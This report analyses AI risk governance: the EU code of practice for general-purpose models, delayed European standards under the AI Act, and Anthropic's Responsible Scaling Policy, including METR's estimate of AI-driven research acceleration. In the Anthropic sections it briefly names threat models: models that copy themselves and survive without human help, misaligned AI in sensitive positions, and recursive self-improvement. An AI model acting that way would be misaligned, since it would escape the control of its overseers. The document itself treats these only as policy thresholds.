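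Some critics also objected to the risks that stayed on the list. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that so much work on the listed categories would draw resources away from risks with better recent evidence. In March, the company welcomed the new rules on how companies justify their releases but described two of the listed categories as among "the most problematic".

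These objections stem from a disagreement about which part of the Act's definition of systemic risk matters more. CDT emphasised the part about rights, while the chairs emphasised the part about high-impact capabilities. Neither reading is absurd, and better measurements of what models can do would not settle the disagreement.

The final chapter keeps the four compulsory risks but requires more work on the others. For each model, the company must list possible systemic risks, based on the types in an appendix, then analyse them and decide which ones the model poses. According to CSET, the company is expected to look for risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also describe this process to the AI Office, so officials can see how it decided to leave a risk out.

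Critics of the third draft therefore secured a requirement that companies look for discrimination, but companies do not have to treat it as a systemic risk. A company that does treat it as one may use other acceptance criteria if risk tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four compulsory risks.

### What the provider decides

Under the final chapter, a company makes most of the decisions about risk itself, including:

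- which capabilities mark the boundary between one tier and the next;
- which safeguards each tier requires;
- how large a safety margin to leave for faulty tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail;
- whether to express a risk in words such as "moderate" or as a probability and an amount of damage;
- when to run lighter tests during development, for instance after a certain amount of time or training compute.

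The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, with reasons. This gives the AI Office some warning, although the company itself defines the tiers.

The company records these decisions in its framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. The company should also give the AI Office a report on the model by the release date. In the report, it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. The report also compares the risks with and without safeguards and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, though officials can ask for more.

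If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after the public can use the model.

The chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve the tiers or the release in advance. An official who disagrees with a company has to argue that its tiers are not measurable or not "appropriate", or that its test results do not support its justification. Arguing that a tier is not appropriate is harder because a measure can be appropriate by following best practice, which the glossary defines as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as working best. If every company sets a high tier for cyberattacks, an official who thinks it is too high can't use industry practice to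 show that.

The AI Office has other ways to press its case. The chapter requires companies to interpret their commitments in line with the Office's guidance, so the Office could publish its own view of where a tier should lie. It can ask for detailed descriptions of the model, the tests and the safeguards, and for a record of key decisions. Because following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, the Office can still argue that a signatory has breached Article 55.

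The second draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions, but the final text requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But companies must normally give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can usually delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators may be the best check on a company that has set its tiers too high, since they can show what the model does however the company has classified it.

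### Criticisms of the process

Participants could influence the text only by persuading the chairs. In the third draft, the chairs wrote that comments had led to "substantial changes", and their notes support this. In response to comments, they renamed a risk, extended the storage period for incident records and relaxed the rules on tiers. But they usually attribute a request to "stakeholders" without identifying them, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether a provider, an academic or a campaign group objected to compulsory tiers for every risk.

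This matters more because providers had separate access through their own workshops. The European Commission justified these by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code, and stated that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions. Providers know things the drafters needed to learn, such as how long a test takes and which safeguards are practical, but they also have the most to gain from flexible tiers. The chairs had a drafting reason for removing the comparable scale, and the notes don't show whether providers had asked for the change. The chairs could have addressed much of the suspicion about providers' influence by publishing a record of who requested each major change.

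The criticism about time is the easiest to support, because the chairs agreed with it. They wrote in the second draft that they had had little time since receiving comments on the first, and that they might not yet have got to some of the passages they left unchanged. Participants had to review that draft over the Christmas holidays, and the working groups met in the same week that comments were due. The chairs said in each draft that they needed more time for consultation, and they finished ten weeks after the deadline. The extra weeks may have improved the text, but they came after the last public comment period.

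### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the largest Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission (2025) published it as three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the AI Act. If Meta has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must still comply with Article 55 of the Act, but without the code's account of what counts as adequate compliance.

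Because the Commission and the member states accepted the code, the Commission did not need to use its power to impose common rules. It can still approve the code through an implementing act. Tightening the code later would be harder because, under the third draft's preamble, companies would have to sign any update, so a signatory that disliked a stricter tier could decline it. The chairs recommended in that draft that the AI Office encourage a full review every two years. They also recommended a faster procedure for emergencies, but had not yet worked it out.

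The Commission can now impose fines, so a dispute over what counts as acceptable could end in a penalty. If the company appealed, the EU's courts would have to decide what "appropriate" means for a risk tier, which the chairs left to the companies.

The Commission also convenes a taskforce of signatories to discuss how to apply the code. The taskforce's third meeting covered harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models might reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Participants considered combining the companies' estimates into a single industry forecast. This would require knowing that one company's next tier means much the same as another's, which the comparable scale in the second draft would have shown.

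## European technical standards for the AI Act

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models, but another large set of duties in the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by their use. Examples include software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, and AI that acts as a safety component in a lift or medical device. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Legislators did not define an acceptable level. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail through their joint committee, JTC 21.

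The European Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (how a provider shows that its system meets the law). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models and was directing companies to the code instead.

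### From request to Official Journal

The Commission issued its first request, M/593, in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It issued an amended request, M/613, in June 2025 to match the final law. The amended request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small businesses and civil society.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, such as AFNOR in France, rather than companies or individuals. Each runs a mirror committee, which follows JTC 21's work, agrees on the country's position and puts forward experts. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in a JTC 21 meeting in Norway in May 2025, and over 1,000 more sat on the mirror committees, according to CADE Project's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025).

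The experts write the drafts in working groups. One group handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and its convenor comes from an organisation that represents small businesses. Other groups handle trustworthiness, cybersecurity, and engineering questions such as datasets and bias.

Once a group reaches consensus, its draft goes to public Enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. After the comments are resolved, the national bodies decide on the revised text in a Formal Vote.

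Large countries have more weight in these votes. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, a draft passes if at least 55 per cent of the members voting support it and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. If 30 national bodies vote, at least 17 must be in favour, but 25 are not enough if the other five countries have more than 35 per cent of the population.

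Once CEN and CENELEC have ratified the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and its own request for the standard. Officials use a checklist agreed with the two organisations. The checklist requires, for example, that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people be able to repeat the tests and get the same result. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

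In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as counsellors to JTC 21. They attend its meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write text. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission maintains that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law. In practice, it can still influence that content, because a standard it won't cite loses most of its value to companies. Drafters therefore have good reason to write what officials say they will accept. In late 2025, for instance, the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could confer a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a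 comprehensive rewrite.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission's first deadline for the standards was April 2025. JTC 21 then aimed for August 2025, but by the meeting in Norway that May its plan had slipped into 2026. Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat, gives August 2026 as the new deadline under M/613. The European Parliament's researchers give August 2025, but that would have allowed only two months from the new request. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027.

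The secretariat blamed the complexity and novelty of the subject, the time it takes to build consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, adds that the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory. He also points out that the EU asked for standards in areas with no state of the art. Usually a committee can write down what good engineers already do. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. That is quite possible even in a committee of 300 if few members know both AI and how to write standards.

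Two drafts from the same working group help to separate these causes. The group agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). According to the newsletter's December edition, the group was still completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft.

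Both drafts needed consensus, so that requirement can't fully explain the delay. The quality management standard sets out which procedures a company should have, and industry has written standards of that kind for decades. The risk management standard has to address harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and its drafters had much less earlier work to draw on. Two drafts are limited evidence, but the chairs of the EU code also found procedures easier to settle than levels of risk. The committee probably added to the delay by handling comments one form entry at a time.

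The original deadline was also unrealistic. The Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It gave 23 months to JTC 21, and the EU did not publish the Act until 14 months into that period. Other committees have taken far longer over more familiar subjects, and Smith mentions the revision of a cement standard that has gone on for more than a decade.

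### The exceptional measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, postponed any new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted a more controversial package, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes.

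The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each finished draft "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed a draft to be published without a Formal Vote if the national bodies approved it at the Enquiry. In that case, the drafters would deal with the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

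Several key people involved opposed the move away from consensus, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Experts in the working groups also raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone.

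This reply answers the worry about the drafting group fairly well, since a few people can write a clearer text than a few dozen, and others still have two chances to criticise it. It does less to justify skipping the Formal Vote. If a consumer group found a serious gap in a draft during the Enquiry, the working group would normally have to consider the comment before the final vote. Under the new procedure, the gap could remain in the published standard unless enough national bodies rejected the whole draft. If the Commission had cited the standard, companies could then rely on it until the next version came out. The boards promised that work on that version would begin immediately after publication, but did not say when it would finish.

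CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, and one was available in October 2026. The table combines ETUC's report of December 2025 with the later briefing from the European Parliament's researchers.

| Standard | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In public Enquiry until 22 January | Published and cited |
| Risk management | Draft due in mid-December | In development |
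| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry planned for 23 January | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry planned for 11 February | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Redrafting after the Commission's review | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February | In development |
| Datasets | Working draft due around the new year | In development |
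| Bias | Working draft due around the new year | In development |

The Commission announced the citation of the quality management standard on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A company that follows the standard can now presume it meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

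The small drafting group can't be credited with this standard, because the working group had agreed on the text before the boards finished meeting. Direct publication may have saved time, if the national bodies did skip the Formal Vote. Even so, about nine months passed between the end of the Enquiry and the standard's citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft that entered a three-month Enquiry in late January 2026 would be cited around January 2027. The measures may have prevented longer delays, but they have not produced the set of standards the boards promised.

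### Later dates and a fallback

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, before any standards were ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026).

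The amending law lists the late standards and delays in appointing national authorities among its reasons for the change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) explains that legislators feared keeping the old date would raise companies' costs too much. Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's original plan. If the rules had started only when the standards were ready, committee members who wanted to postpone the rules would have had a reason to slow the drafting.

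The Commission has a stronger fallback in Article 41, which lets it set its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", through an implementing act when standards are missing or inadequate. Providers that follow them get a presumption of conformity, and those that don't must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use this power for now, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

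Instead of writing common specifications, Commission officials have been preparing guidelines that would explain what they expect from companies but create no new obligations. Guidelines are quicker to write and less likely to offend the standards bodies, but they would give companies less legal certainty because they carry no presumption of conformity. The Commission is reluctant to write common specifications, perhaps because a much smaller staff would have to answer the questions that 300 experts have struggled with. A credible threat to write them could still make the committee work faster.

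### How much risk is acceptable

For thresholds, the most important of these texts is the risk management standard, because it has to explain how a provider should apply the word "acceptable" in Article 9. Public accounts of the draft describe its progress and its structure, which starts with definitions, then sets requirements for a risk management system, then covers the process itself. They don't settle whether the standard fixes an acceptable level of risk, but there are good reasons to expect it to leave the level to the provider.

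The standard has to work for very different systems. A limit on the chance of injury might suit an AI component in a lift, but it would be meaningless for software that marks exams. The working group also set aside early work on a catalogue of risks to finish the main text sooner, and planned to resume that work in 2026. Without that catalogue, the experts are unlikely to have agreed on a limit for each risk. There is also a precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

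The Commission's checklist makes it harder to write a clause that just tells companies to decide what is acceptable, because such a clause would leave plenty of room for arbitrary choices. The drafters could satisfy the checklist by describing how to make the decision, including what evidence a company needs, whose interests it must consider and what it must write down. The result would resemble the EU code, in which each company sets and justifies its own risk tiers.

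Two hypothetical companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and each finds that its product wrongly rejects qualified women two percentage points more often than equally qualified men. The first company has set its limit at one point, so it must fix the software, while the second has set its limit at three and documented its reasons. If the standard regulates only the process, both may have followed it. An authority that thinks three points is too many would then have to show that the second company's product breaks the law even though the company followed the standard.

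ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, takes the process approach further by setting out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. Managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities, staff assess risks and the effects of systems on people, and the organisation chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation follows this process. Because the organisation sets its own risk criteria, the certificate is evidence of orderly management, not of any particular level of safety.

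Many companies wanted to use an existing standard, and the EU generally prefers international standards where they fit. But the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects an applicant who never finds out, the employer's objectives may not suffer, but the applicant has still been harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on individuals and society, which narrows the gap, but a company could still meet its own objectives and fall short of the Act.

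CEN and CENELEC have nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to an Enquiry for adoption as a European standard, but adoption would not automatically make it a harmonised standard. EN 18286, which the committee wrote specifically for Article 17, is the first harmonised standard under the Act and does provide the presumption of conformity. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is mainly about how a company organises its work, so it doesn't settle what level of risk is acceptable either.

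### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

The committee's membership matters if it sets limits or decides how companies should choose them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, concluded that the technology industry dominates the work. The group interviewed more than ten people active in AI standards and studied social media and public documents. It named Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies deeply involved, and argued that independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and short of money.

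In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

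The Commission disputed the claim of industry dominance, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is useful but inconclusive. The questionnaire covers only the people who answered it, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for client lists. A headcount is also a poor guide to who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on an internal platform, where the list of members gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

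The Commission also defended industry's role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a reasonable argument against excluding companies, but the committee could include their engineers and still publish the names of the companies that employ them.

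The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. The consumer organisation receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year and the trade unions 366,000 euros, but these sums cover work on every kind of standard, from toys to batteries. The organisations told the Commission's evaluators that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for them to contribute.

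The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said the public has no overriding right to see drafts or minutes before then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own and sell the standards. It added that anyone can comment during the Enquiry. By that stage, however, the experts have made most of their choices, and under the October 2025 measures a comment might not change the first version.

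In a letter dated 30 April 2026, included in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to include more people, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to require more openness.

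On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of technical standards for the AI Act more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding. But most of the standards are still in draft, so if the Commission acts on the request, the public could learn who is writing them before they take legal effect.

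## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic can revise its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, far faster than a European committee can finish a standard. It has published nine versions, five of which took effect between February and July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 8 July. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of the world order.

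### Who drafts and approves the policy

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. The Trust cannot veto a change. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not see a change until it is in force.

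The policy doesn't provide for a public consultation, but readers have influenced some of its wording. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, which it reworded in version 3.1 less than six weeks later.

Most decisions under the policy go through a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts write it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development should go ahead. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

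Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers. These powers help the Trust challenge a risk assessment, but the board still sets the thresholds.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually broad job, which includes proposing amendments, approving decisions and interpreting unclear wording. As checks on this role, staff can report breaches anonymously and at least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports. About once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

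### Changes from 2023 to 2025

The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold margin for further scaling between a tested model and a dangerous one. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found small breaches. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin.

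Version 2.0, published in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that sets its own rules can always remove a numerical requirement it has failed to meet.

Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 required only more tests and faster preparation for such a model, because Anthropic had come to believe that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

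In March 2025, version 2.1 split that threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. In May, version 2.2 narrowed a security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect the models it covered against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its files.

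### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic kept its main promise through all these changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The table compares version 2.2 with the latest text.

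| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay required in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Set standards for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |
| Entry-level AI research | Its own threshold | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold left open | No threshold |
| Plans for safety work | No published roadmap | Public goals, with progress graded openly |
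| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Compulsory for some heavily redacted reports, or if the Trust asks |

Anthropic must now delay a model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a case at least as strong.

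Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic left this case out deliberately. It argues that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It admitted that such a situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

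Politics was another reason. In a blog post quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic wrote that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety had made little progress at the federal level.

Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust Anthropic and one another, though he credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. He reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the rewrite, considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

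Anthropic's promise was never as firm as many readers assumed, because the company could change the earlier versions of the policy too and had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. GovAI also welcomed the Risk Reports but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

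Anthropic's argument about competition is strong for a company that would be replaced by a worse one, but the new policy is weak in how it handles doubt. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to wait if it was unsure that its safeguards were adequate, whereas version 3.4 does not require it to wait if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are. Companies keep such information secret, so Anthropic will often be unsure.

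### The missing cyber threshold

Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a possible danger, but described the exact threshold as "not clear at present". Anthropic planned to keep assessing the risk and settle the matter in a later version. Version 3.0 dropped the category instead, and the policy's changelog doesn't explain why. Version 3.4 has thresholds only for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and for automated research.

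Nobody can use Anthropic's policy to work out when a model's hacking ability should prevent its release, even though AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. Hesitating to set a cyber threshold is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them as well as criminals exploit them, and most cyberattacks fall well short of the extreme harms the policy covers. But Anthropic could have given these reasons and still specified the kind of attack that would qualify.

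As a signatory of the EU code of practice, Anthropic must still define risk tiers for cyber offence and give them to the AI Office. It keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the office may have a cyber threshold that the public can't read.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic sets a threshold for models' ability to do AI research because faster research could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If each generation of models helps build a better one, the company may have little time to test each generation. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor without human help.

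By early 2026, Anthropic was finding the lower of its two research thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold when it rewrote the policy two weeks later. The new section on misaligned AI systems covers some of the same danger, but does not include a test of whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

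Anthropic can now find that its models have crossed the remaining threshold in either of two ways. The first is that they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
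- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the developer would have to achieve that in one year to double the rate.

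In the same example, doubling the speed of research is not enough to meet the threshold. Suppose AI makes two years' worth of improvements to algorithms possible in one year, while compute grows as usual. Algorithms then improve 9-fold and compute grows 3-fold, for a combined gain of 27-fold. That gain would take a year and a half at the baseline rate, so progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

The baseline has changed more than once. The test in version 3.0 was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the pace of 2018 to 2024 into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress in capabilities. Anthropic must now check whether its progress is twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

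Version 3.4 settled another dispute, over whether the threshold is met when AI only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose a capability index rose by 12 points a year in the best period before AI helped much, and would now rise by only 5 without AI. If AI keeps the increase at 12, it has more than doubled the pace of progress from what it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend could continue without accelerating. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

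A company in that position would depend on AI for more than half its progress and might understand less of its own research, yet it would not have crossed the threshold.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Before the autumn, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of staff had a small sample and imprecise questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

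Anthropic then gave METR much more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

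The score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since that month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

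METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Employees gave far higher figures for their own work, and in informal polls users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

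METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. For example, a researcher might spend 60 per cent of her time writing code and the rest waiting for experiments. If a model makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes only 5 per cent of her original time, but the waiting still takes 40 per cent. She finishes in 45 per cent of the time, so she is only about 2.2 times as fast.

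The benchmark estimate is better evidence but has weaknesses. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

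Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it harder to dismiss the estimate as an outsider's misunderstanding.

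### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's position changed within a few weeks. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

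The next statements came in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares its three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

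The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

These statements are consistent because they cover different things. The September finding covered the progress Anthropic had measured so far, and the system card covered one model. The determination covered the company's overall progress, including unfinished models. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, and a company can reasonably expect its pace to double before any released model shows that it has.

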